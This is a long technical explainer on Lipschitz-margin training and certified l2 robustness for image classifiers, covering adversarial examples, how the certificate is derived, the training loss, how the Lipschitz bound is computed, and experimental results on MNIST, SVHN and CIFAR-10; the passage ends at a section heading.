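# Lipschitz-margin training and its successors in certified robustness

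## What does a robustness certificate promise?

Lipschitz-margin training trains neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, so that a short calculation can prove that small changes to the input won't change a prediction. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) introduced the method. The proof for a single prediction is called a robustness certificate, and it gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the network's answer. Researchers wanted such proofs because image classifiers were found in 2013 to be vulnerable to small changes, and many later defenses failed.

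### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this optimisation problem exactly is hard, so they searched for approximate solutions. For every network they studied and every image, they found an altered image that people could hardly tell from the original and that the network got wrong. They called these images adversarial examples.

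Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel made one small network misread every digit. With random noise of that size, it misread 2.2%, compared with about 2% of clean digits. Testing a network on noisy pictures will therefore not reveal the problem.

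Many defences followed, and the evidence for most of them was that the known attacks had failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Its attacks broke six completely and one in part. The usual attack computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the network's error rises fastest as the pixels change, takes a small step that way and repeats. All seven defences disrupted this computation, which can be done without making the network any harder to fool. Some first cleaned the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. Athalye and his co-authors kept the cleaning step when computing the output but treated it as changing nothing when computing the gradient. Because a cleaned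 image looks much like the original, the resulting direction was good enough. Against defences that altered the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Four of the seven defences, taken on their own, ended with 0% accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

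Attacks kept breaking defences even after testing became more careful. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen further defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attributes such failures to people tuning the existing attacks on the existing defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work badly on a new one. For example, some newer defences add dummy classes to the network's outputs. Standard attacks stop once any class overtakes the true one. A dummy class is the easiest to raise, and raising it does the defender no harm. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), standard test suites therefore severely overestimate the robustness of these defences. *Laundering AI Authority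 with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none can. A proof can show this if it starts from an exact statement of what the attacker may do, but failed attacks can't, however many there are.

### What the attacker may do

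In the threat model used here, the attacker knows everything about the network and may add any perturbation δ to the image, as long as δ has a small l2 norm. This norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation of length 1, and changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives one of length 0.28. Tsuzuku and colleagues call a ball of radius c around an image a guarded area if the true class keeps the highest score for every δ shorter than c.

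A certificate for a small l2 ball covers only a narrow set of changes to an image. A person may not notice if the whole image shifts sideways by one pixel, but the l2 length of that change can be large enough to put the shifted image outside the ball, where the certificate does not apply.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), usefully separates robustness from certification. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the boundary where the label changes, but that distance may be tiny. A certified radius is a lower bound on this distance. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so the challenge is to certify large radii with a practical amount of computation.

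### Logits, margins and Lipschitz constants

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Softmax can turn the logits into probabilities, but it doesn't change their order. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. When the network is in use, the true class is unknown, so the margin is computed with the predicted class instead.

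The Lipschitz constant limits how far an attacker's change to the input can move the outputs, where the margin is measured. It is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input, so if the constant is 2, moving the image by 0.1 moves the vector of logits by at most 0.2. For a differentiable function with a single output, the constant is equivalently the greatest length of the gradient anywhere (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

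The global constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only pairs near one given image, so the local constant is never larger and can be considerably smaller. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a global bound of 15.8 for one CIFAR-10 network trained to keep that bound small, while the steepest slopes found near the test images averaged 3.7. But a local constant has to be computed separately for every image. With a global constant, a single computation after training is enough, and certifying an image then takes no more computation than running the network on it.

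Computing either constant exactly is too hard for a large network, so certification uses a Lipschitz bound, a number that the true constant does not exceed. The classic method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, known as the spectral norm. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two inputs further apart, so it contributes a factor of at most 1. The product of the spectral norms therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

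Products of per-layer Lipschitz bounds grow fast. Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight convolutional and fully connected layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. Multiplied together, these bounds come to about 790,000, not counting any normalisation layers. The researchers noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

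### Deriving the certificate

Suppose a network with Lipschitz bound L correctly classifies an image as class t, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. By the definition of L, the logit vector moves by at most L‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

Now pick any rival class i. Let a be the change in the logit of t and b the change in the logit of i. The lead of t over i changes by a − b, so the attacker wants a to be negative and b positive. Both changes draw on one budget, because the squares of all the logit changes add up to the square of the total movement:

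a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖)²

If the attacker uses the whole allowed change to lower the true class's score, the lead shrinks by L‖δ‖. Splitting the change evenly lowers the true class's score by L‖δ‖/√2 and raises the rival's by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by √2 L‖δ‖. No other split shrinks it more, because if the two scores change by a and b, then 2(a² + b²) − (|a| + |b|)² = (|a| − |b|)², which cannot be negative.

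The same limit applies to every rival, including one that started in third or tenth place. Hence

new margin ≥ old margin − √2 L‖δ‖

and the prediction cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

This is the basic certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The factor √2 applies to the l2 norm. Luo and colleagues prove the general version, in which the factor is 2^(1 − 1/p) for the lp norm. If input and output changes are both measured by their largest component (the l∞ norm), the factor is 2, because each logit can then change by the full amount regardless of how much the other changes.

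The derivation does not depend on how the attacker finds δ, so a cleverer attack cannot invalidate the result as long as L is an upper bound and the computer's arithmetic is reliable.

The 2018 paper also gives a sharper form, which its experiments use. Suppose the last layer is an ordinary linear one, in which class i has a weight vector w_i, and let L_sub bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. The lead of t over i then depends on the earlier layers only through the difference w_t − w_i, so a perturbation can shrink it by at most L_sub ‖w_t − w_i‖ ‖δ‖. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals i, of

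(logit of t − logit of i) / (L_sub ‖w_t − w_i‖).

This radius is never smaller than the basic one if L in the basic form is L_sub times the spectral norm of the last layer, and it can be much larger. For example, if two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their difference has length 0.89, whereas √2 times the spectral norm of the layer is 1.79, so the sharper form doubles the radius. The radius grows because the weight vectors are similar, so a change in the earlier layers' output that raises one logit tends to raise the other too. Since the divisor is different for each rival class, the class that limits the radius may not be the runner-up.

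### A worked example

Suppose a network with L = 2 gives an image the logits 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The margin is 2, so the basic certified radius is 2 / (√2 × 2), or about 0.71. A perturbation of that length can move the logit vector by at most 1.41 in Euclidean distance. This is just enough to create a tie by lowering the first logit from 3 to 2 and raising the second from 1 to 2, so any shorter perturbation leaves the first class ahead.

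Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies every logit by ten. The softmax probability of the winning class rises from 82% to almost 100%, but the margin and L both rise from 2 to 20, so the radius is still 0.71. High confidence is therefore not evidence of robustness, and neither is a large margin on its own. Brau and colleagues show this on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24. The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound, and Lipschitz-margin training works on that ratio directly.

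### Three kinds of accuracy

Each certificate applies to a single image. To judge a whole network, researchers fix a test radius ε and ask what share of test images the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to that size. This share is the true robust accuracy, and nobody can compute it exactly for networks of any useful size. Researchers can, however, measure three figures that bound it.

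Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly when a particular attack perturbs the images within radius ε. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Certified accuracy (verified-robust accuracy in some papers) is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate at ε may still be safe.

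Leino and colleagues report all three for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, using a standard gradient attack:

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained for certification | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

The true robust accuracy of the certified network lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. For the ordinary network, it lies between zero and 31.9%, since an image without a certificate may still be robust. In exchange for certification, the network loses almost nine points of clean accuracy, as the first column shows.

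The upper limit found by an attack can be well above the true robust accuracy. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports an adversarially trained MNIST network on which a new attack brought the measured accuracy more than 22 percentage points below the figure from a strong standard attack. A stronger attack cannot bring the accuracy below a valid lower limit.

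Even a valid certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. If the network classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will classify every input in the ball as a dog. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which no current method comes close to supplying. A network that labels every image "dog" has an unlimited certified radius on all of them. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only test images the network classifies correctly, so it is the figure to use rather than the average radius.

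### The usual test radii

With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, most results in this field use l2 radii of 0.3 and 1.58 on MNIST, 36/255 (about 0.141) on CIFAR-10, and 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

The MNIST radius of 1.58 is much more demanding than the CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255. A perturbation of length 1.58 spread evenly over an MNIST digit changes each pixel by about 14 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This is close to the size Szegedy and colleagues needed in 2013 to make a small network misread all its training digits, an average of 0.058 per pixel, or a length of about 1.6. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about two thirds of a step, less than an ordinary image file can record. An attacker confined to whole steps could change 1,296 of those values by one step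 each. A certificate at this radius is a real guarantee, but against changes much too small for a person to see.

A certified accuracy means little without its radius. Leino and colleagues, using the same training method, certified 95.7% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 0.3 and 62.8% at 1.58.

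## How does Lipschitz-margin training work?

The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 L, so training can enlarge it by raising the margin, lowering the Lipschitz bound L, or both. Ordinary training already raises margins, because the usual loss falls as the true class's lead grows, but it doesn't limit L. Most researchers on the problem before 2018 therefore worked on L. Lipschitz-margin training combines the margin and L in a single loss.

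### Earlier work on the Lipschitz constant

Szegedy and colleagues bounded L layer by layer. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training to improve accuracy on new images, but did not try it. They also showed how to find the spectral norm of a convolution, a layer that slides a small grid of weights (the kernel) across the image. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different frequencies, and a convolution acts on each frequency separately, as a small matrix. The layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices.

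Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a certificate that uses only the slopes near the image. For each rival class, it divides the predicted class's lead in score by the steepest slope of that lead within a distance R of the image. The result is a safe distance, but only up to R, because the slope may be greater farther out. For example, if the lead is 2 and its steepest slope within a distance of 1 is 2.5, no change smaller than 0.8 can raise the rival's score above the predicted class's. If the steepest slope within 0.5 is 2, the division gives 1, but the guarantee extends only to 0.5. A search over R finds the largest guaranteed distance for each rival, and the smallest of these distances is the certified radius.

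They worked this out for networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks the amount of computation rises rapidly, because the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately. They also compared their local certificate with one based on a global constant. For one hidden layer, this global certificate is the sharper form given earlier, with ‖w_t − w_i‖ in the divisor. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was on average only 13% to 69% as large as the local one, depending on the dataset and training method. They attributed the gap to good classifiers being nearly flat over large regions and changing sharply between them, so that the sharp transitions alone determine the global constant. They concluded that for deep networks such guarantees would be "too coarse to be useful". But they had not trained any of these networks specifically to keep the global bound small, since their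 own training penalty acted on the slopes at the training images.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1. After each ordinary training step, they applied a second update to the layer's weight matrix W, which pulls its rows towards length 1 and towards right angles with each other:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

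This update turns each singular value s into s + βs(1 − s²), so values above 1 shrink and values between 0 and 1 grow. With β = 0.0003, their setting for CIFAR-10, one update only reduces a singular value of 2 to 1.998. Ordinary training steps keep changing the weights between updates, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that the method therefore gives no strict limit on the Lipschitz constant.

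A residual network adds a layer's output to its input, and the sum of two functions with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a constant of 2. In Parseval networks, Cisse and his co-authors replaced the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant at 1.

*Parseval Networks* tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, and did not compute certificates. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, a perturbation about one hundredth as long as the image left the Parseval network with 55.4% accuracy and an ordinary network with 44.6%. Under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, the Parseval network scored 69.1% and the ordinary one 67.2%, while adversarial training brought the ordinary network to 84.9%. The gain was real but uneven, and a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness.

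Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added the squared spectral norm of every layer to the training loss. Weight decay, an older technique, penalises the squares of all the singular values and so shrinks a layer's output in every direction, whereas the new penalty acts only on the largest. They aimed to improve accuracy on new images and gave no certificates. With very large training batches, their penalty gave higher accuracy than weight decay in every test, for instance 69.7% against 67.1% on CIFAR-100. With small batches the results were mixed.

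Lipschitz-margin training uses their method for estimating the spectral norm with little computation, described below. For convolutions, however, they applied it to the kernel laid out as a matrix, whose spectral norm can be smaller than the convolution's. This matrix describes the kernel at a single position, but neighbouring positions overlap, so one input value affects several outputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the convolution's norm can be up to √n times the matrix's norm, where n is the largest number of positions that use the same input value. For an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel moving one pixel at a time, n is 9, so √n is 3.

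### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

Scaling down a network's logits lowers L but, as in the earlier worked example, leaves every certified radius unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues raised this objection to Parseval networks. The theory behind those networks shows that a perturbation of length ε raises the average loss by at most √2 Lε. This bound is correct, but if a network gives all classes nearly equal logits, an attack can change its predictions while hardly changing the loss. Brau and colleagues make the same point about networks with a known Lipschitz constant of 1, whose certified radii are valid but close to zero unless training also accounts for the margin.

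Batch normalisation caused a second problem. This common layer divides each channel (one of the parallel maps of values that a convolution produces) by the channel's typical spread, then multiplies it by a learned factor γ. After training, the spread is a fixed number σ, so the layer multiplies the channel by γ/σ if we ignore a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If γ is 1 and σ is 0.1, the layer stretches the channel tenfold.

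Suppose a penalty halves the weights of the convolution before a batch normalisation layer. The convolution's spectral norm and the spread of its output also halve. Batch normalisation then divides by a number half as large, which restores the original scale. The penalty has gone down, but the network computes the same function as before, so its Lipschitz constant is unchanged. According to Tsuzuku and his co-authors, both Cisse's team and Yoshida and Miyato used batch normalisation in their experiments but did not account for it when controlling the Lipschitz constant, so the normalisation layers cancelled the effect of regularising the weights.

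The two teams also disagreed about orthogonal weights. Tsuzuku's team argued that if all singular values are close to 1, a layer cannot discard features it doesn't need, and that these features may be a cause of adversarial examples. Cisse and colleagues had presented the same property as a strength. In the third layer of their fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 82% of the available dimensions were needed to describe 99% of the variation in the data, compared with about 0.5% under ordinary training. They interpreted this as better use of the network's capacity. Later designers mostly agreed with Cisse's team on the constraint, though not necessarily on the method. According to Brau and colleagues, layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 are now by far the most common choice in certified networks. Many of these layers are orthogonal.

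### The loss

The user of Lipschitz-margin training first chooses a training radius c, the distance within which predictions on the training images should be provably safe. By the basic certificate, an image of class t is safe up to c if its logit beats every other logit by at least √2 cL. Tsuzuku's team turned this condition into a loss by giving every wrong class a head start of exactly that size. One training step goes as follows:

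1. Run a batch of images through the network to get their logits.
2. Compute the Lipschitz bound L from the network's current weights.
3. For each image, add √2 cL to every logit except that of the true class.
4. Apply softmax and the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss, including the part that runs through L, and update the weights.

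The additions exist only during training. In use, the network classifies with its original logits.

Take the earlier example of an image with logits 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, where the first class is the true one and L is 2. Its ordinary cross-entropy is about 0.20. With c = 0.5, the addition is √2 × 0.5 × 2, or 1.41, so the wrong logits become 2.41 and 1.91 and the loss rises to 0.64. The true class still leads, as it should, since the image's certified radius of 0.71 is larger than 0.5. Other values of c give:

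| Training radius c | Added to wrong logits | Logits in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.0, 2.41, 1.91 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.0, 3.83, 3.33 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 14.14 | 3.0, 15.14, 14.64 | 12.62 |

At c = 1, the true class no longer has the highest logit because the certified radius is less than 1. In general, the true class keeps the highest logit after the addition exactly when the certified radius exceeds c. Training on the altered logits is therefore an ordinary classification problem in which an image counts as correct only if it is certified at c. Tsuzuku and his co-authors say that if the original training procedure maximises the number of correctly classified training images, the new one maximises the number with a guarded area larger than c. This holds for the training images, but whether test images get equally large radii is an empirical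 question.

Step 5 distinguishes this method from requiring a larger fixed margin. If L were fixed, the network could meet any margin requirement by scaling up its logits. Here, scaling the logits also scales L, so the head start grows too. In the example, multiplying the last layer by ten reduces the loss at c = 0.5 from 0.64 to 0.003, because the image already meets the requirement and scaling only widens the remaining lead. At c = 1, the same change raises the loss from 1.54 to 8.29, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would fall almost to zero. Scaling therefore lowers the loss on images with a certified radius above c and raises it on images where a rival class, given the head start, overtakes the true class.

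Minimizing the loss also reduces L directly. With the logits held fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to L is √2 c(1 − p), where p is the true class's probability after the addition. In the example with c = 0.5, p is 0.53 and the slope is 0.33, so reducing L from 2 to 1.9 would lower the loss by about 0.03. The slope is steeper for images that barely meet the requirement than for those that meet it easily. Since L is a single number for the whole network, every image in the batch contributes to reducing it.

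Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting √2 cL from the true logit has the same effect as adding it to all the others. Brau and colleagues write the loss in the second form, which researchers later modified in several ways. The sharper certificate can be used in the same way by adding c L_sub ‖w_t − w_i‖ to the logit of each class i, so the logit increases less when the class's weight vector is similar to that of the true class.

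### Choosing c and keeping training stable

A larger c makes the network less sensitive to changes in the image, but past some point the network also becomes less accurate. Two images of different classes a distance D apart cannot both have guarded areas of radius c if c is greater than D/2, because the areas would overlap and no classifier can give both labels to the points they share. As c grows, more pairs of training images conflict in this way.

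With a very large c, the best solution is a constant function, which gives every image the same logits. In the table, the example image has a loss of 12.62 at c = 5. A constant function has L = 0, so nothing is added to any logit, and with three equal logits the loss is log 3, or 1.10. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe their method as an interpolation between the original network, which can represent complicated functions but is extremely steep, and constant functions, with c setting the position between them.

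They also found that training could become unstable, and used two remedies. The first reduces the addition for images that do not yet meet the requirement, by multiplying it by a factor α. This factor is the margin divided by √2 cL, clipped to between 0 and 1. If the network misclassifies an image, the margin is negative, so α is 0 and the image gets the ordinary loss. If the image is already certified at c, α is 1 and the full addition applies. In between, the addition equals the margin, which raises the runner-up's logit to that of the true class. For the example image at c = 1, α is 0.71, the wrong logits become 3.0 and 2.5, and the loss is 0.96 instead of the 1.54 given by the full addition.

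Lipschitz-margin training treats α as a constant when computing the gradient, even though α contains L. Between the two cut-offs, the L in α cancels the L in the addition, so if the gradient also ran through α, the gradient from images in this range would no longer lower L. The gradient from misclassified images doesn't lower L in either case, so the network learns to classify an image correctly before it learns to make that classification robust.

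The second remedy is to start with a small c and raise it steadily to its target over the first five epochs (passes through the training data), because strong regularisation at the start could also disrupt training.

Tsuzuku and his co-authors suggest using a separate value of c for each pair of classes, since telling humans from cats matters more than telling Angora cats from Persian cats. If the example image had c = 0.5 for the first wrong class and 0.1 for the second, the logits for those classes would become 2.41 and 0.78, and the loss would be 0.51. They also suggest combining the method with adversarial training, using a smaller c, or none, for images that an attack has already altered.

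### Computing the Lipschitz bound

The method needs a new value of L at every training step, so the calculation has to be fast. It also has to be differentiable, meaning that it must yield a gradient showing how each weight affects L. Tsuzuku and colleagues build the bound for the whole network from bounds for its parts. If two functions have Lipschitz bounds L₁ and L₂, three rules cover the usual ways of combining them:

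| Combination | Bound | Example with bounds 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: one function takes the other's output as its input | L₁L₂ | 12 |
| Addition: the network adds the two outputs | L₁ + L₂ | 7 |
| Concatenation: the network places the outputs side by side | √(L₁² + L₂²) | 5 |

The first rule holds because the second function can stretch a change that the first has already stretched. The second rule holds because the two changes may point the same way and add up. The third holds because the two changes occupy separate coordinates, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, do not affect the bound because they cancel when one output is subtracted from another.

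For linear layers, the bound is the spectral norm, which the method estimates by power iteration. Power iteration starts with a random vector u, multiplies it by the layer's matrix M and then by its transpose Mᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value. If the singular values are 3 and 1, the first part grows relative to the second by a factor of 9 per round, or 729 after three rounds. Soon u points almost entirely in the direction that M stretches most, and the length of Mu is close to the spectral norm.

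Multiplying by Mᵀ is awkward for a convolution because programmers don't write out its enormous matrix. They would normally have to code the transposed operation separately for each type of layer. Tsuzuku's team avoided this by noting that MᵀMu is half the gradient of ‖Mu‖² with respect to u. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, so the same code works for any linear layer.

One round per training step is enough, as Yoshida and Miyato had already found, because the weights change so little between steps that the previous u is still a good starting point. The layer processes u alongside the images, as if it were one more example in the batch, and the length of the output for u is the estimate of the spectral norm. Computing the gradient of the loss also gives the gradient with respect to u, which points in either the same direction as MᵀMu or the opposite one. After rescaling,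 this gradient becomes the next u. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as one extra image per batch, which is less than 1% of the work for a batch of 128.

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, which is good enough for training but not for a proof. For the final certificate, Tsuzuku and his co-authors therefore derived a bound on the estimation error that holds with a stated probability. They mention computing the singular values directly as an alternative.

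### Normalisation, pooling and activations

After training, batch normalisation is a linear layer whose spectral norm is the largest |γ|/σ of any channel. Tsuzuku and colleagues ran power iteration on this layer and the preceding convolution as a single linear map, which gives a tighter bound than multiplying their separate norms. Suppose the convolution stretches one channel by 4 and another by 1, and batch normalisation then multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. The product of the separate norms is 4 × 3 = 12, but the combined map stretches the first channel by 2 and the second by 3, so its norm is 3.

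Two practical difficulties remained, both with batch normalisation. During training, batch normalisation uses the spread of the current batch, which depends on the images in it. The bound instead uses the running average that the network will use after training, and the team found that this restrained the Lipschitz constant effectively in practice. The second difficulty arises when power iteration runs on a normalisation layer alone. The vector u soon has a single non-zero entry, for the channel with the largest factor. The other entries stay at zero when the layer multiplies them, so the estimate misses the change if another channel's factor later becomes the largest. Adding a little random noise to u at every step solves this.

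Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small window of values with its maximum or average. A pooling layer's Lipschitz bound depends partly on how much the windows overlap. If every window's operation has a Lipschitz bound B and no input value belongs to more than n windows, the layer's bound is √n B. For a maximum, B = 1, so max pooling over separate 2 × 2 windows, where n is 1, has a bound of 1. If the windows are 3 × 3 and move two pixels at a time, some values belong to four windows and the bound is 2. For the average of a 2 × 2 window, B = 1/2, so average pooling over separate windows halves the network's bound.

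An activation function acts on each value separately, so its Lipschitz bound is its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. For instance, a network made of a convolution with batch normalisation (joint norm 3), ReLU, average pooling over non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows and a final linear layer of norm 2 has L = 3 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

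## How much did the 2018 method certify, and did tighter bounds help?

Tsuzuku and colleagues tried the method on a small network for handwritten digits and on a much larger one for photographs of house numbers. They reported the median certified radius over the test images. The figures for certified accuracy at a fixed radius, now the usual measure, come from later reruns.

### Handwritten digits

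The small network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. After ordinary training, its median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover changing nine pixels by one step each on the 0 to 255 scale. After Lipschitz-margin training, it was 1.02. Changing a single pixel gives a perturbation of length at most 1, so the certificate rules out every one-pixel attack for more than half the test digits.

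A perturbation of length 1.02 changes each pixel by only 0.036 when spread evenly over the image. Kolter and Wong had already trained the same network to withstand any change of up to 0.1 per pixel on more than 94% of digits. Their method takes far more computation, but it gave the stronger guarantee against an attacker whose changes are limited separately for each pixel.

Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the certified radii with the results of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Against the ordinary network, DeepFool's median perturbation had length 0.97, about 80 times the median certified radius. Against the network trained for margin, its perturbations were typically 1.72 times the certified radius. The margin-trained network's typical certified radius was slightly larger than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network.

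To see where the gap came from, they split it into a chain:

margin / computed bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation

Dividing each quantity by the one before it shows how much of the distance that step loses:

| Step | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound to global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global to local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
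| Local constant to smallest perturbation found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, most of the gap came from calculating the bound. Exact local constants would have improved on an exact global constant by only 13%, and would still have left the radius 1.82 times too small. After Lipschitz-margin training, all three steps were much tighter. Adversarial training did not tighten the last step, where the ratio was above 2.4.

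These ratios are estimates. For the local constant, the team added random noise to an image 100 times and took the steepest gradient they found. They used the largest of these values over all images as the global constant. Random sampling can miss the steepest points, and all the samples were near the test images, so this method may well understate the difference between global and local constants. The overall ratio of 1.72 doesn't depend on these estimates.

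### House numbers

The larger test used SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, and a wide residual network with 16 layers. As far as the team knew, nobody had tried to certify a network this large. With a training radius of 0.01, the median certified radius was 0.029, which covers changing about 54 of the image's 3,072 colour values by one step each. Networks trained with weight decay, spectral norm regularisation or the Parseval method gave no comparable guarantee.

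The team then replaced some convolutions that skip pixels with average pooling followed by a convolution, and raised the training radius to 0.1. The median certified radius rose above 0.08, which is equivalent to changing about 400 colour values by one step each. Clean accuracy fell from 96.4% to 86%.

They also attacked the networks trained with the original settings, using 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient method:

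| Training | Clean | Attack size 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

None of the figures under attack is certified. The smallest attack size in the table is about seven times the median certified radius, and the attack started only once from each image, so a stronger attack might have lowered every figure. Still, the same attack was run on all four networks, and the difference at size 0.5 is large. The two older Lipschitz methods did no better at that size than plain weight decay.

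### Later reruns and a lighter variant

The certified accuracies that people now quote for Lipschitz-margin training come from a 2020 paper on a competing method, *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, in which Lee, Lee and Park trained networks with the 2018 method for comparison. On MNIST at radius 1.58, a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers reached 40.6% certified and 86.5% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the best certified accuracy was 38.1%, from a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. A wide residual network with nearly twice as many parameters reached 33.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, training produced a constant function, which the 2018 paper had warned could happen at large training radii.

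Leino and colleagues repeat the 40.6% and 38.1% in a table of results from the original papers, but the 2018 paper contains neither number. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, so these figures may understate what the 2018 method can do.

In an earlier paper, *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples*, Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki (2018) found that the method over-regularises when the training radius or the Lipschitz bound is large, so training is slow and the network may fit even its training data poorly. On MNIST, they had trouble reaching a radius of 0.5. They proposed adding √2 cL only to the highest wrong logit. If the true class still leads after that addition, it has the required lead over every other class too, so the condition for a certificate stays the same. But the penalty is smaller. For the earlier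 image with logits 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, L = 2 and c = 0.5, the loss is 0.49 instead of 0.64.

With a training radius of 1 on MNIST, the lighter version's average margin met the requirement from the fifth epoch, while the original's did so from about the 35th. On SVHN with a training radius of 0.2, the lighter version reached 93.6% clean accuracy after 100 epochs, while the original reached 78.5%. Under attack, the lighter version was more accurate for perturbations shorter than about 0.7 and slightly less accurate beyond that. Ono and colleagues gave no certified accuracies. Their description of the original method omits its two stabilising measures, the reduced addition for uncertified images and the gradual increase in c. If their runs omitted these too, the comparison overstates the new version's advantage.

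### Why multiplying layer bounds is loose

Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Their matrices are diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2). Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their true norm is 1. The bound is exact only when the direction the first layer stretches most is also the direction the second stretches most, and here the second layer shrinks it. Ten such pairs in a row have a bound of about a million and a true norm of 1.

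Replacing both matrices with the identity gives the same function with a bound of 1, and this remains true with a ReLU between them. Lipschitz-margin training penalises the computed bound, so it favours weights for which the bound is tight. This probably explains much of the fall from 39.9 to 1.42 in the first step of the chain. The remaining looseness still lowers accuracy, because training has to keep the network's slopes lower than the certificate really requires. Researchers therefore looked for tighter bounds that needed little enough computation to use in training.

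### Following boxes through the network

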